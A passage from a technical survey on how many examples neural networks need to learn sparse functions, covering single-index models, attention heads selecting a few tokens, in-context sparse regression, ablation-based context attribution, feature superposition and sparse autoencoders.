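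The generative exponent s takes this into account. It is the smallest degree at which the average of the Hermite polynomial in t, given y, is nonzero for some values of y. Every polynomial has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and it is 2 exactly when the polynomial is even, since t and −t then give the same label. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives y = t²exp(−t²) as an example with s = 4. Each value of y below the maximum comes from one value of t² below 1 and one above 1. Weighted by their probabilities, the two contribute equal and opposite amounts to the average of t² − 1, so that average is zero for every label.

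Using the same batch twice transforms the labels, which ordinary one-pass SGD on the squared loss doesn't do. After the first step on an example, the neuron's weighted sum on that example has shifted by an amount that depends on y, so the gradient in the second step is a nonlinear function of y. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) uses this to learn any polynomial single-index model from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever its information exponent q. One-pass SGD needs about $d^{q-1}$ examples when q is at least 2, which is d² for t³ − 3t. Without sparsity the rate can't fall below order d, because θ has d unknown entries.

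### The best known rate for sparse single-index models

Chen and colleagues combined label transformation with sparsity, in results first presented in 2025. If k grows faster than some fixed power of d but more slowly than √d, their method recovers θ almost exactly from order

$$(k\log^3k)^s\,\log d$$

examples. The logarithm of d survives and, up to logarithms of k, $k^s$ replaces k. They also proved that every statistical query algorithm with a reasonable number of queries needs about $k^s$ examples, up to powers of log d. For k above √d, a version of the method that ignores sparsity needs about $d^{s/2}$ examples, or about d if s is 1, and the lower bound for s of at least 2 is again the same up to logarithms.

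The network has d neurons, and neuron m starts with its only weight on input m. At each step, the method averages the gradients of many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron, which cancels much of the noise. Each perturbation has k nonzero weights. Randomly chosen positions would overlap with the true support with a probability of only about k²/d, or 1% for d = 10,000 and k = 10, and the method would need about d/k² times as many examples. Chen and colleagues therefore make every perturbation of neuron m include input m, so the perturbations of the k neurons that start on relevant inputs always overlap with the support. The method then keeps the k largest entries of each averaged gradient, finds the neuron whose kept entries are strongest, and copies those entries to all neurons, and two such steps are enough.

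The logarithmic factors are large at moderate sizes. In the running example, $k^s$ is 10 for s = 1 and 100 for s = 2, but the full expression is about 1,100 and 137,000, before any constants. Unlike ordinary training, the method requires the values of k and s, a specially chosen loss and activation, and new perturbations at every step. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the perturbations are unnecessary when s = 1, and that about k examples, up to logarithms, are then enough even for k above √d. A fully connected network that starts with one weight per neuron would then match the Lasso's dependence on k and d for an unknown nonlinear g.

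## Attention and dependence on a few tokens

The pruning and perturbation methods above make a fully connected network sparse by treating each input separately. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can ignore most of its input without them. It receives a sequence of T tokens, each a vector of p numbers representing, for example, a word or an image patch. If the output depends on only k of the tokens, T plays the role of d, and the question is whether the number of training examples must grow like T or only like log T.

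### How one head selects k positions

An attention head gives each token a score $s_t$, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs a weighted average:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t a_t\,Vx_t.$$

The score of token t is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. The head computes the key vector from token t with a trainable matrix, and the value matrix V is also trainable. The head uses the same matrices at every position, so for tokens of dimension p = 64, its query, key and value matrices have 12,288 weights in total, regardless of the number of tokens T. A single neuron in a fully connected layer would have 640,000 weights for T = 10,000.

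If k = 10 tokens have score R and all the others have score 0, the ten tokens together receive the following share of the total weight.

| Score R | Share for T = 10,000 | Share for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% |

Multiplying T by 100 raises the score needed for a given share by only log 100, or about 4.6.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, used this to build a head that reads k chosen bits out of T. Since the head treats all positions alike, each token has to encode its position. Token t is the sum of a vector for its bit and a vector $v_t$ for its position. Let S be the set of chosen positions and $u = \sum_{i\in S} v_i$. If the position vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the score $R\,v_t\cdot u$ is R for the chosen positions and 0 for the rest.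 The matrix V maps a 0 bit to +1 and a 1 bit to −1, so the output is close to the average of these signs over S.

The average is −1 only if all k bits are 1, so a threshold on it computes their AND. A small feedforward network after the head can compute any other function of the number of ones, including parity. An arbitrary function of the k bits can also depend on which bits are 1, so the construction for that case uses k heads, each reading one position, and a feedforward network whose size grows like k2ᵏ.

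Exactly orthogonal position vectors would need T dimensions, but nearly orthogonal ones need far fewer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, use T random sign vectors as position vectors, each with of order k log T entries. The matrix with these vectors as columns has the restricted isometry property, which makes it a compressed sensing matrix. With a restricted isometry constant of 0.1, they can choose a u whose inner product is exactly 1 with each of the k chosen position vectors and at most 0.125 in absolute value with every other. The vector u therefore encodes a list of k positions in about k log T numbers.

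### A capacity bound that grows with log T

Edelman and colleagues also bounded how many noticeably different functions a head can compute when its weight matrices have limited norms. The covering number N is the size of the smallest collection of functions such that every function the head can compute is within ε of a member of the collection on all n training inputs. They proved that

$$\log N \lesssim \frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log(nT),$$

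where B depends on the weight norms, the length of the tokens and their dimension p, but not directly on T. The gap between the error on the training set and the error on new data is then at most of order $B\sqrt{\log(nT)/n}$, up to further logarithms. For fixed B, the number of examples that guarantees a given gap grows only like log T.

The proof relies on the fact that if every score changes by at most ε, the softmax attention weights change by at most 2ε in total, however many tokens there are. This holds because the absolute values of the derivatives of all the weights with respect to all the scores sum to $2\sum_t a_t(1-a_t)$, which is less than 2. So it is enough to approximate the scores on each of the nT training tokens. Each score is a linear function of its token, and the covering number of linear functions depends only weakly on the number of points.

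B grows with T for the head that selects k positions. The head's score R and the dimension of its position vectors both have to grow like log T, so the full bound is a power of log T. Edelman and colleagues note that the bound could become linear in T if training also adjusts the position vectors. For deep transformers, the bound grows exponentially with depth unless the weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1.

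*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) bounds the VC dimension of transformers whose weights can be any real numbers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way, and it determines the number of examples needed in the worst case. For transformers with L layers, W weights and sequences of T tokens, where attention goes entirely to the tokens with the highest score, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW). Some of these transformers nearly reach this bound, so the factor log T is unavoidable. It arises because a sequence of T tokens can hold every possible combination of about log₂ T labels, one combination per token, and a head that can pick out any one token can produce any of these combinations.

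Yang and colleagues point out that some other bounds for transformers with limited weight norms don't depend on T. This is consistent with their result, because limited norms also limit the scores, and a head with limited scores can't concentrate on a few tokens once T is large.

### The best fit and the fit that training finds

A capacity bound applies to the network in the class that fits the training data best, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. One attention head and a small feedforward network can compute a parity of 10 bits out of 10,000, and the number of examples in the capacity bound grows only as a power of log T. But the statistical query bound for parities also applies to transformers, so learning this parity with noisy gradients is infeasible.

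Edelman and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the AND of three hidden bits among T input bits, with T from 100 to 800 and 50 to 200 training examples. Unlike a parity, an AND is correlated with each of its bits. They ran 50 trials per setting and counted a trial as successful if accuracy on new data exceeded 99%. The number of examples needed for half of the trials to succeed grew more slowly than T. In example runs with T = 400, the network overfitted with 100 examples and learned the rule with 200. Counting the possible sets of three bits shows that any method needs at least 43 examples when T = 400, because an AND of three bits is usually 0 and each label therefore supplies only about half a bit of information.

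Every run fitted its training set perfectly, so in the failed runs training found the wrong fit. An eightfold range of T is also too narrow to distinguish log T from a small power of T. The position vectors in these experiments were trainable, and in that case the capacity bound could be linear in T.

They also trained transformers on parities of three bits, with T = 10, 15 and 20 and a fresh batch of 2,048 examples at each step. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing and then dropped abruptly, as with the other networks described above. They did not measure how the number of examples needed grows with T.

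### Gradient descent on token selection

Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent succeeds on a related task. The input consists of T Gaussian tokens and a list of k positions, chosen at random for each example, and the correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions. Because the input lists the relevant positions, the attention layer doesn't have to find a hidden support. It only has to learn to match the list with the positions, using the same rule for every position.

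When all weights start at zero and the position vectors are orthogonal, the whole training process reduces to two numbers. One is the overall scale of the output. The other, C, multiplies the match between the list and each position vector, so each listed token receives the weight

$$\frac{1}{k+(T-k)e^{-C}}.$$

The attention weight on each of the k relevant tokens starts at 1/T and approaches 1/k as C grows. With learning rate η, the loss falls below ε after about $T^2p/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, up to logarithms. A second theorem covers shorter position vectors, with about k log T entries for constant k, if the network averages over random draws of these vectors. In simulations with T = 200, a transformer that received new position vectors at every step also worked on sequences of up to 400 tokens, while one with fixed vectors did not.

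A fully connected network whose first layer has fewer than Tp neurons can't solve the task exactly, whatever its depth. The first layer then loses at least one direction of the input, and Wang and colleagues prove that the squared error is at least

$$\frac{T-k}{Tk(T-1)}.$$

For T = 200, k = 3 and p = 5, the lower bound on the error from one missing neuron is only 0.0017, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1.67. But the bound increases by this amount for each missing neuron, so a first layer with 500 neurons instead of 1,000 has an error of at least 0.82.

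These results concern the width of the network, not the number of examples. The theorems on gradient descent use the population loss, the exact average over all possible inputs, and Wang and colleagues list a bound on the number of examples as an open question.

### Counting examples for regression on a few tokens

In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study how many examples a network needs to learn a task that depends on a few tokens. Each position i comes with its own list of k positions, and the output at i is a function g of the tokens at those positions. They assume that the tokens have light-tailed distributions, that a two-layer network with M neurons approximates g well, and that each token already contains nearly orthogonal codes for its own position and the listed ones.

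Their upper bound is for a one-layer transformer with k heads, chosen to have the smallest training error among all those with limited weight norm. Its error on new data exceeds a constant multiple of the error in approximating g by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Mk(p+k)+k^3+kp^2}{n}},$$

up to logarithms of n and T, if the network clips very large outputs. The sequence length therefore hardly matters. With fewer than k heads, some functions g remain out of reach however many examples there are.

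The lower bound for fully connected networks already holds for the simplest case, in which the output is a linear function of one listed token and the list is the same for every position. Suppose that training ends at a stationary point of the loss with an l2 penalty on the first layer. Each first-layer neuron's weights are then a combination of the training inputs, as in the proofs for rotation-invariant algorithms. With Gaussian tokens and an output of variance 1, the worst-case error is at least

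$$1-\frac{n}{Tp}.$$

For T = 10,000 and p = 10, half the variance remains unexplained after 50,000 examples, even with unlimited width. Recurrent networks, which read the sequence one token at a time, fall in between. They can learn the task from a number of examples that grows like a power of log T if all positions share one list, but that number must grow at least as fast as some power of T if the lists differ.

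The upper bound for transformers again applies to the transformer that best fits the data, which training may not find. However, the attention weights in a trained transformer did match the theoretical construction. In experiments with the optimiser AdamW, the number of examples needed also grew much faster with T for fully connected networks than for transformers.

### Hidden and fixed positions

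The relevant token need not be labeled in the input. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, studied sequences in which one token determines the output and can be identified from a linear projection of the tokens. They showed that a simplified attention layer learns this structure during training. According to *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025), linear regression on the whole sequence does poorly on such tasks because the relevant token's position varies between sequences.

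*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) calculates how many examples a related task takes. The relevant token is shifted along a few hidden directions, and each head has to learn one of them. In the limit of large p, the heads learn a direction only once n/p passes a sharp threshold, and they learn stronger directions first. The number of examples therefore grows in proportion to p, as expected for a direction with p unknown entries. The calculation keeps the sequence length T fixed, so it doesn't show whether the number of examples grows with log T.

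The attention task closest to recovering a fixed support is one where the relevant positions are the same in every example and the input doesn't indicate which they are. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent finds such positions with a one-layer transformer whose scores depend only on position. The excess loss after t steps is Θ(1/t). But the proof assumes training on the population loss rather than a finite sample, and the score matrix has T² trainable entries, so neither the theorem nor the capacity bound shows that about k log T examples are enough.

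*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions. The transformers learned the most important group first and then the others in stages. With less training data, they completed fewer stages.

### Sparse regression from examples in the prompt

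A transformer can also do sparse regression through in-context learning, without changing its weights. The prompt contains n examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of an unknown function and a new input, and the transformer predicts the output for the new input.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts that each used a new random function. On functions with 3 nonzero weights out of 20, the transformer predicted better than least squares and about as well as the Lasso. With k = 3 and d = 20, k log(d/k) is about 6, while least squares needs 20 examples for exact recovery. The basis pursuit bound given earlier guarantees recovery from about 16 examples. That is close to 20, so d = 20 is too small to test whether the number of examples needed grows like log d.

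Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved that transformers can implement the Lasso with near-optimal accuracy. One layer can carry out one round of iterative soft thresholding. Suppose that the last token holds the current estimate z of the weights and token i holds $x_i$ and $y_i$. The gradient of the squared error is

$$\frac1n\sum_i (z\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

The bracket is an inner product between (z, −1) and $(x_i, y_i)$, so attention can use it as the score of token i, with $x_i$ as the value. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with a ReLU divided by the number of tokens. Two heads with opposite signs then reproduce the score exactly, because max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0) = s. The feedforward part of the layer computes the thresholding step as max(z − t, 0) − max(−z − t, 0) for each entry of z.

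The Lasso's guarantee also applies to such a transformer, so for well-behaved inputs it needs order k log d examples in the prompt. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which L + 1 layers approximate L rounds. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) shows that a transformer can also run a version of the unrolled thresholding networks mentioned earlier.

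These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may find others. In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024), transformers trained on sparse regression used many heads in the first layer to preprocess the data and a single head in each later layer to improve the estimate. The paper proves that an algorithm of this form improves on least squares, ridge regression and plain gradient descent, but doesn't explain how training arrives at it.

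### Prompt examples and training tasks

The k log d count applies only to the examples in the prompt. The transformer must first learn from its training tasks that the functions are sparse and how to exploit this. Garg and colleagues' standard training run used 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, so the model saw 32 million different weight vectors. For dense linear functions, a model trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors reached a similar error. That model had not simply memorised the training functions, because its error on a new function was less than 0.001 when given 40 examples, while the closest training vector would have given an error of about 0.5.

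Bai and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of training sequences is enough for their constructions, if training finds the best fit. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, found that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of tasks to come close to the best possible predictions. But their tasks have dense Gaussian weights, so the best method is ridge regression rather than a sparse one.

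For a broader class of regression problems, *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) bounds the error by the larger of two terms. The first falls with the prompt length n, roughly like $n^{-1/3}$. The second depends on n²/Γ, where Γ is the number of training prompts. The bound therefore keeps shrinking as prompts get longer only if Γ grows faster than n².

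## Sparse recovery applied to trained models

In the previous sections, a network had to learn a sparse function from examples. Researchers also use sparse recovery to analyse trained networks, and a trained network can help recover signals. The table shows what d, k and n stand for in each use, and who or what determines the measurement matrix.

| Use | d | k | n | Measurement matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
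| Explaining an output | parts of the input, or combinations of parts | those that affect the output | runs of the model on incomplete inputs | the investigator chooses it |
| Reading features from a layer | features the layer can represent | features active on one input | neurons in the layer | training determines it |
| Recovering a signal with a trained network | entries of the signal | nonzero entries, or inputs of a generator | physical measurements | an engineer chooses it within the limits of a device |

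### Explaining an output by removing parts of the input

Suppose a language model answers a question about a long document, and we want to know which sentences led to the answer. We can remove some sentences, run the model again and record how likely it still is to give the same answer. Each such run is an ablation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, approximate the result by a linear function of which sentences remain. Let $v_j$ be 1 if sentence j stays and 0 if it goes, and let p(v) be the probability of the original answer. Their approximation is

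$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_jv_j.$$

ContextCite uses the logarithm of the odds because it can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. It chooses each ablation uniformly from all subsets of the sentences and fits the weights with the Lasso. The weight $w_j$ is the score of sentence j.

The Lasso is suitable because few sentences affect the answer much. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the answer by a factor of at least two, and the number of relevant sentences was often small even in long documents. In one example with 98 sentences, two accounted for most of the effect, and 32 ablations gave an accurate fit. For d = 98 and k = 2, the earlier bound for basis pursuit with Gaussian measurements is 19, so 32 is about what we would expect from the theory.

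The theory fits well because the investigator chooses the measurements. Substituting $v_j = (1+s_j)/2$ turns the measurement matrix into a matrix of independent random signs $s_j$, apart from a constant column. A random sign matrix with on the order of $k \log(d/k)$ rows has the restricted isometry property. The model's response is not exactly linear, but products of several independent signs are uncorrelated with each single sign, so the nonlinear part acts much like noise and does not systematically distort the estimated weights.

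Random ablations can also reveal causes that single removals miss. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing just one doesn't change the answer. A random ablation removes both a quarter of the time. If the response is 1 when at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise, the best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 1/2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models on two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries. They measured how far the answer's probability fell after removing the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random ablations. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single removals, and using up to 256 ablations improved its results further. When the document contained planted malicious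 instructions, ContextCite gave them the highest score in more than 95% of cases.

These experiments support the method, but there is no guarantee that a particular output is nearly linear and sparse. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove a guarantee under a different assumption. They estimate the effect of removing each token separately, and treat the output as a smooth function of how strongly the model suppresses each token. The function is stable if its Taylor coefficients shrink fast enough with their degree. Their algorithm then estimates all the effects to within order ε from order

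$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations, however long the prompt is. Stability limits the total squared size of the coefficients, so only order 1/ε tokens can be hard to estimate, and the algorithm removes those one at a time. Each of the other evaluations costs more than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internal computations. The algorithm also inherits the weakness of single removals, because it assigns no effect to either of two redundant sentences.

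### Interactions between parts

A linear fit can also mislead when words interact. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes the output as a weighted sum of products of the signs $s_j$, as in the earlier section on nonlinear functions, and looks for the few products with large weights. For 1,000 words there are about 8 × 10¹² products of up to five signs, too many to list as columns for the Lasso.

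SPEX avoids the list by choosing its ablations in a structured way. It picks eight random subsets of the words and ablates according to all 256 combinations of them, where a word in two of the combined subsets cancels out. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs then gives 256 numbers, one per bin. Each number is the sum of the weights of all products in its bin, and the random subsets determine which bin each product falls into.

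If a bin contains only one large weight, SPEX can identify its product. It repeats the 256 runs with a fixed set of words switched between present and masked in every pattern. This reverses the sign of the bin if the set contains an odd number of the product's words, so each repetition gives one parity of the unknown product, which has at most t words out of d. Finding the product from these parities is again a sparse recovery problem, in arithmetic modulo 2, and an error-correcting code solves it with about t log₂ d repetitions. SPEX does this for three independent choices of subsets and subtracts the weights it has already found, which uncovers others in the same bins.

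With t = 5, the total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ d runs, or about 38,000 when d is 1,000 words. If 200 weights fall at random into 256 bins, each has a 46% chance of being alone in its bin in any one round, and an 84% chance of being alone in at least one of the three rounds. SPEX avoids the computational hardness of noisy parities because it can choose its inputs.

Kang and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the model's output each method predicted for new random ablations. SPEX improved on methods that score each part separately by up to 20%. On questions that require combining several sentences, it also recovered more of the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls this comparison with annotations weak because the annotations are flat lists, while SPEX produces logical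 combinations.

SPEX takes about 20,000 runs for 100 parts, which is a lot of computation for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They found that large interactions are usually nested. When a product had one of the largest weights, so did more than 80% of the products formed by removing one of its members. This resembles the staircase property that helps gradient descent find relevant inputs one at a time. Boosted decision trees also learn such functions well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the results of random ablations and extracts the products' weights from them.

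About 200 weights were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on two tasks. With 100 parts, there are d = 7.9 × 10⁷ products of up to five parts, so k log(d/k) is about 2,600 for k = 200. That is close to the 2,000 runs that would remain after a tenfold reduction. Butler and colleagues regard such bounds only as a rough guide. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output 15% to 25% better than the Lasso on single parts, and the Lasso stopped improving as the number of ablations grew.

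Both methods depend on sparsity. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without it, and they leave a theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) provides independent evidence for sparsity. In its experiment, the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a language model's output on all masked versions of a prompt with little error. However, that experiment used a different kind of interaction, and a function that is sparse in one set of candidates can be dense in another.

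### Removing heads or training examples

The same approach works for parts of the model itself. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switches off random groups of attention heads and uses sparse regression to find those that matter for a task. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 300 evaluations identified five heads for mathematics problems. Removing them had an effect comparable to removing the five found by ProxySPEX, which used 500 evaluations to search only 96 heads.

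*STRIDE* (2026) looks for the few training examples that influenced a prediction, using measurements on subsets of the training data. Dense random subsets would each contain half of the data. Recovery can also work with order k log(d/k) measurements on sparse subsets if they form an expander, meaning that any small group of examples appears in nearly as many subsets as if no two examples shared one.

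### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is a question or mentions dogs. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer represents its input as a sum of directions, one for each active feature. If z lists the d feature values and the columns of A are the directions, the activations of the n neurons are a = Az. This has the same form as compressed sensing, with the neurons as measurements. If at most k features are active at once, on the order of k log(d/k) neurons can represent d features, so d can grow exponentially with n/k.

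A layer that represents more features than it has neurons is in superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks kept only about as many as the layer had neurons. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, with some interference between them.

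*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which one neuron stores two features. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the activation is $h = z_1 - z_2$. A ReLU decoder estimates the features as max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0). These estimates are wrong only when both features are active, so the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% for p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half for any p.

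The half is a special case of a general limit. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder explains at most n/d of their variance on average, because n neurons can capture at most n of the d independent directions. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, that is 10%. A nonlinear decoder such as basis pursuit can recover sparse features exactly from far fewer than 10,000 neurons.

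### What a linear readout can recover

A neuron in the next layer can't run basis pursuit, because it only has a weighted sum of the activations to work with. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons are enough for each feature to have a weighted sum that is within ε of its value on every k-sparse input, with values between −1 and 1. They proved that order k² log d neurons are enough and that at least order

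$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac dk$$

are necessary for constant ε. The number of features can therefore still be exponential in n/k², but the number active at once can only grow like √n instead of n.

For the upper bound, we can read each feature with its own unit-length direction. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k, the k active features together change any reading by less than ε. Random directions in n dimensions have inner products of at most about $\sqrt{4\log d/n}$, so order k² log d neurons are enough.

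The lower bound comes from the d × d matrix of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. This matrix has ones on the diagonal and rank at most n, so a theorem of Alon implies that every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes, meaning that the readout for one responds strongly to the other. By Turán's theorem, there are then enough interfering pairs that some readout responds to 2k other features by more than ε/k each in absolute value. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and activating those k features together causes an error above ε. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinear function after the weighted sum does not remove this limit for binary features.

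This lower bound concerns the worst combination of features. For a typical combination, the disturbances have random signs and mostly cancel. Each is of size about 1/√n, so k of them add up to about √(k/n) instead of k/√n. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for random directions, a fixed set of active features and no noise, all d readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

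$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

The table applies these results to d = 10,000 and k = 10. For the linear readout, each feature is 0 or 1 and is classified as active if its reading is above 1/2, so ε = 1/2.

| Decoder | Neurons for one fixed set of active features | Neurons for every set of ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | 152 | 610 |
| Linear readout and a threshold | 1,160 | 14,700 by the construction above |

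The figure of 14,700 exceeds the number of features, so giving every feature its own neuron would be better. With 1,160 neurons, a typical set of features is readable, although a linear decoder would explain at most about 12% of the variance. Most of the remaining variance is weak interference on the thousands of inactive features, and the threshold removes this interference.

An older construction also needs only order k log d numbers for most input vectors. *Sketching and Neural Networks* (Daniely, Lazic and colleagues, 2016) assigns each of d binary inputs to one of about $2.7k$ bins at random, and repeats this t times. A bin is 1 if any of its inputs is active. To read an input, a single ReLU neuron checks whether all t of its bins are 1, and is wrong with probability at most $e^{-t}$. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and 14 repetitions, about 390 numbers are enough to read all the inputs correctly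 99% of the time. The representation isn't linear, though, because a bin is 1 however many of its inputs are active.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activations. Its hidden layer has many more neurons than the layer under study, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each hidden neuron corresponds to one feature and that its outgoing weights give that feature's direction.

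The encoder computes one weighted sum per hidden neuron and then applies a ReLU or keeps the k largest values, so it has the limits of a linear readout, as Vompa points out. In the running example with random directions, basis pursuit could recover a typical set of ten features from a layer with 300 neurons, while the guarantee for a linear readout requires 1,160 neurons. Since transformers can implement iterative sparse recovery, a language model may be able to use features stored this way that a standard autoencoder can't read.

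One remedy is to refine the encoder's estimate over several steps. At each step, Vompa's version computes the part of the activations that the estimate doesn't explain, uses it to update the estimate, and keeps the k largest entries. An earlier design, MP-SAE, finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next. In Vompa's experiments, subtracting one feature at a time worked better for language models, where a few features have much larger values than the rest. The difference was smaller for vision models, whose feature values are more even.

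Autoencoders also have to find the feature directions. Compressed sensing assumes that the matrix A of these directions is known, but in a trained model it is not. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that the task then becomes sparse coding, which estimates the directions and the feature values together. The directions have about nd unknown entries. Each activation vector gives n equations but adds at least k unknown feature values, so recovery needs at least about nd/(n − k) activation vectors, which is more than d. The k log(d/k) count therefore applies to the number of neurons and not to the number of activation vectors, which are easy to collect.

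Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied when a trained classifier's activations allow this kind of recovery. In their model, the labels depend on sparse features through a matrix in which any 2k columns are linearly independent. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, the part of the activations that the classifier uses is a linear function of the features, and only one k-sparse vector fits it. This is the uniqueness condition from the start of the report, so it doesn't guarantee that recovery tolerates errors. The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. In their simulations, the Lasso recovered the features almost perfectly when it had examples of their true values to learn from. Dictionary learning without such examples did worse as more features became active.

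The right dictionary may not be obvious even if every activation fits exactly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a reason to prefer one dictionary over others when A is well-behaved and feature values are non-negative. Any dictionary with one fewer feature that still fits every activation exactly must use twice as many features for some activation.

Real feature directions also differ from random ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. The overlap helps detect both when they occur together, but makes an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read. Similar directions also mean that columns of A are correlated, which weakens the guarantees for basis pursuit and the Lasso. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as in linear superposition if a linear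 decoder recovers nearly all its variance. Correlations can make this possible for many features at once, because correlated features vary in fewer than d independent directions. Nobody can check the restricted isometry property of an unknown matrix, so whether a language model's features meet the conditions of compressed sensing is an open question.

### Generators in place of sparsity

A trained network can also replace the assumption of sparsity. A generative model G turns k numbers into a signal with d entries, such as an image. Given measurements y = Aw, Bora and colleagues proposed in 2017 to look for the input z whose output G(z) fits the measurements best, and to use G(z) as the estimate. As Kamath and colleagues recount, they proved that with order k log(Lr/δ) Gaussian measurements the estimate ŵ satisfies

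$$\|\hat w - w\|_2 \le C\min_{\|z\|_2\le r}\|w-G(z)\|_2 + \delta,$$

where L again limits how much G stretches distances and r limits the length of its inputs. This matches the lower bound given earlier, so the number of measurements can't be improved in general.

For a ReLU network with D layers of at most W neurons, order kD log W measurements are enough, and the extra error δ disappears. As with k-sparse vectors, the logarithm of the number of flat k-dimensional pieces containing the signals determines the number of measurements. The k-sparse vectors lie in $\binom dk$ such pieces, one for each support. In the network, each neuron of the first layer is active on one side of a flat boundary in the k-dimensional input space, and W such boundaries create at most about $W^k$ regions. After D layers there are at most about $W^{kD}$ regions, and the network is linear on each of them, so its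 outputs lie in at most about $W^{kD}$ flat pieces.

For k = 20, D = 3 and W = 500, kD log W is about 370, whether the image has a thousand pixels or a million. The same bound applies to k-sparse vectors, because Kamath and colleagues' network, mentioned earlier, generates all of them. The network uses two inputs for each nonzero entry. The angle of the pair determines the entry's position and sign, and the pair's distance from zero determines its size. The network has order kd neurons per layer, so the ReLU bound gives order k log d measurements, the same as for ordinary sparse recovery.

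These guarantees assume that we find the best z, but the problem is nonconvex, so gradient descent may stop at a worse one. They also depend on the signal being close to something the generator can produce. For a signal unlike the training data, the first term on the right may be large, and more measurements won't reduce it, because an estimate of the form G(z) can't be closer to w than the nearest output of G. If a generator has learned only from scans of healthy people and can't produce a tumour, the estimate won't show one, however many measurements we take. Basis pursuit also does badly with few measurements when a signal isn't sparse, but its error falls as n grows, and it recovers any signal exactly from d independent noiseless measurements.

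### Unrolled networks

Instead of the prior, one can train the solver, as in the unrolled networks mentioned earlier, where each layer performs one round of iterative soft thresholding. If the columns of A are suitably scaled, layer ℓ computes

$$x^{\ell} = \mathcal{S}\big(W_1x^{\ell-1} + W_2\,y\big),$$

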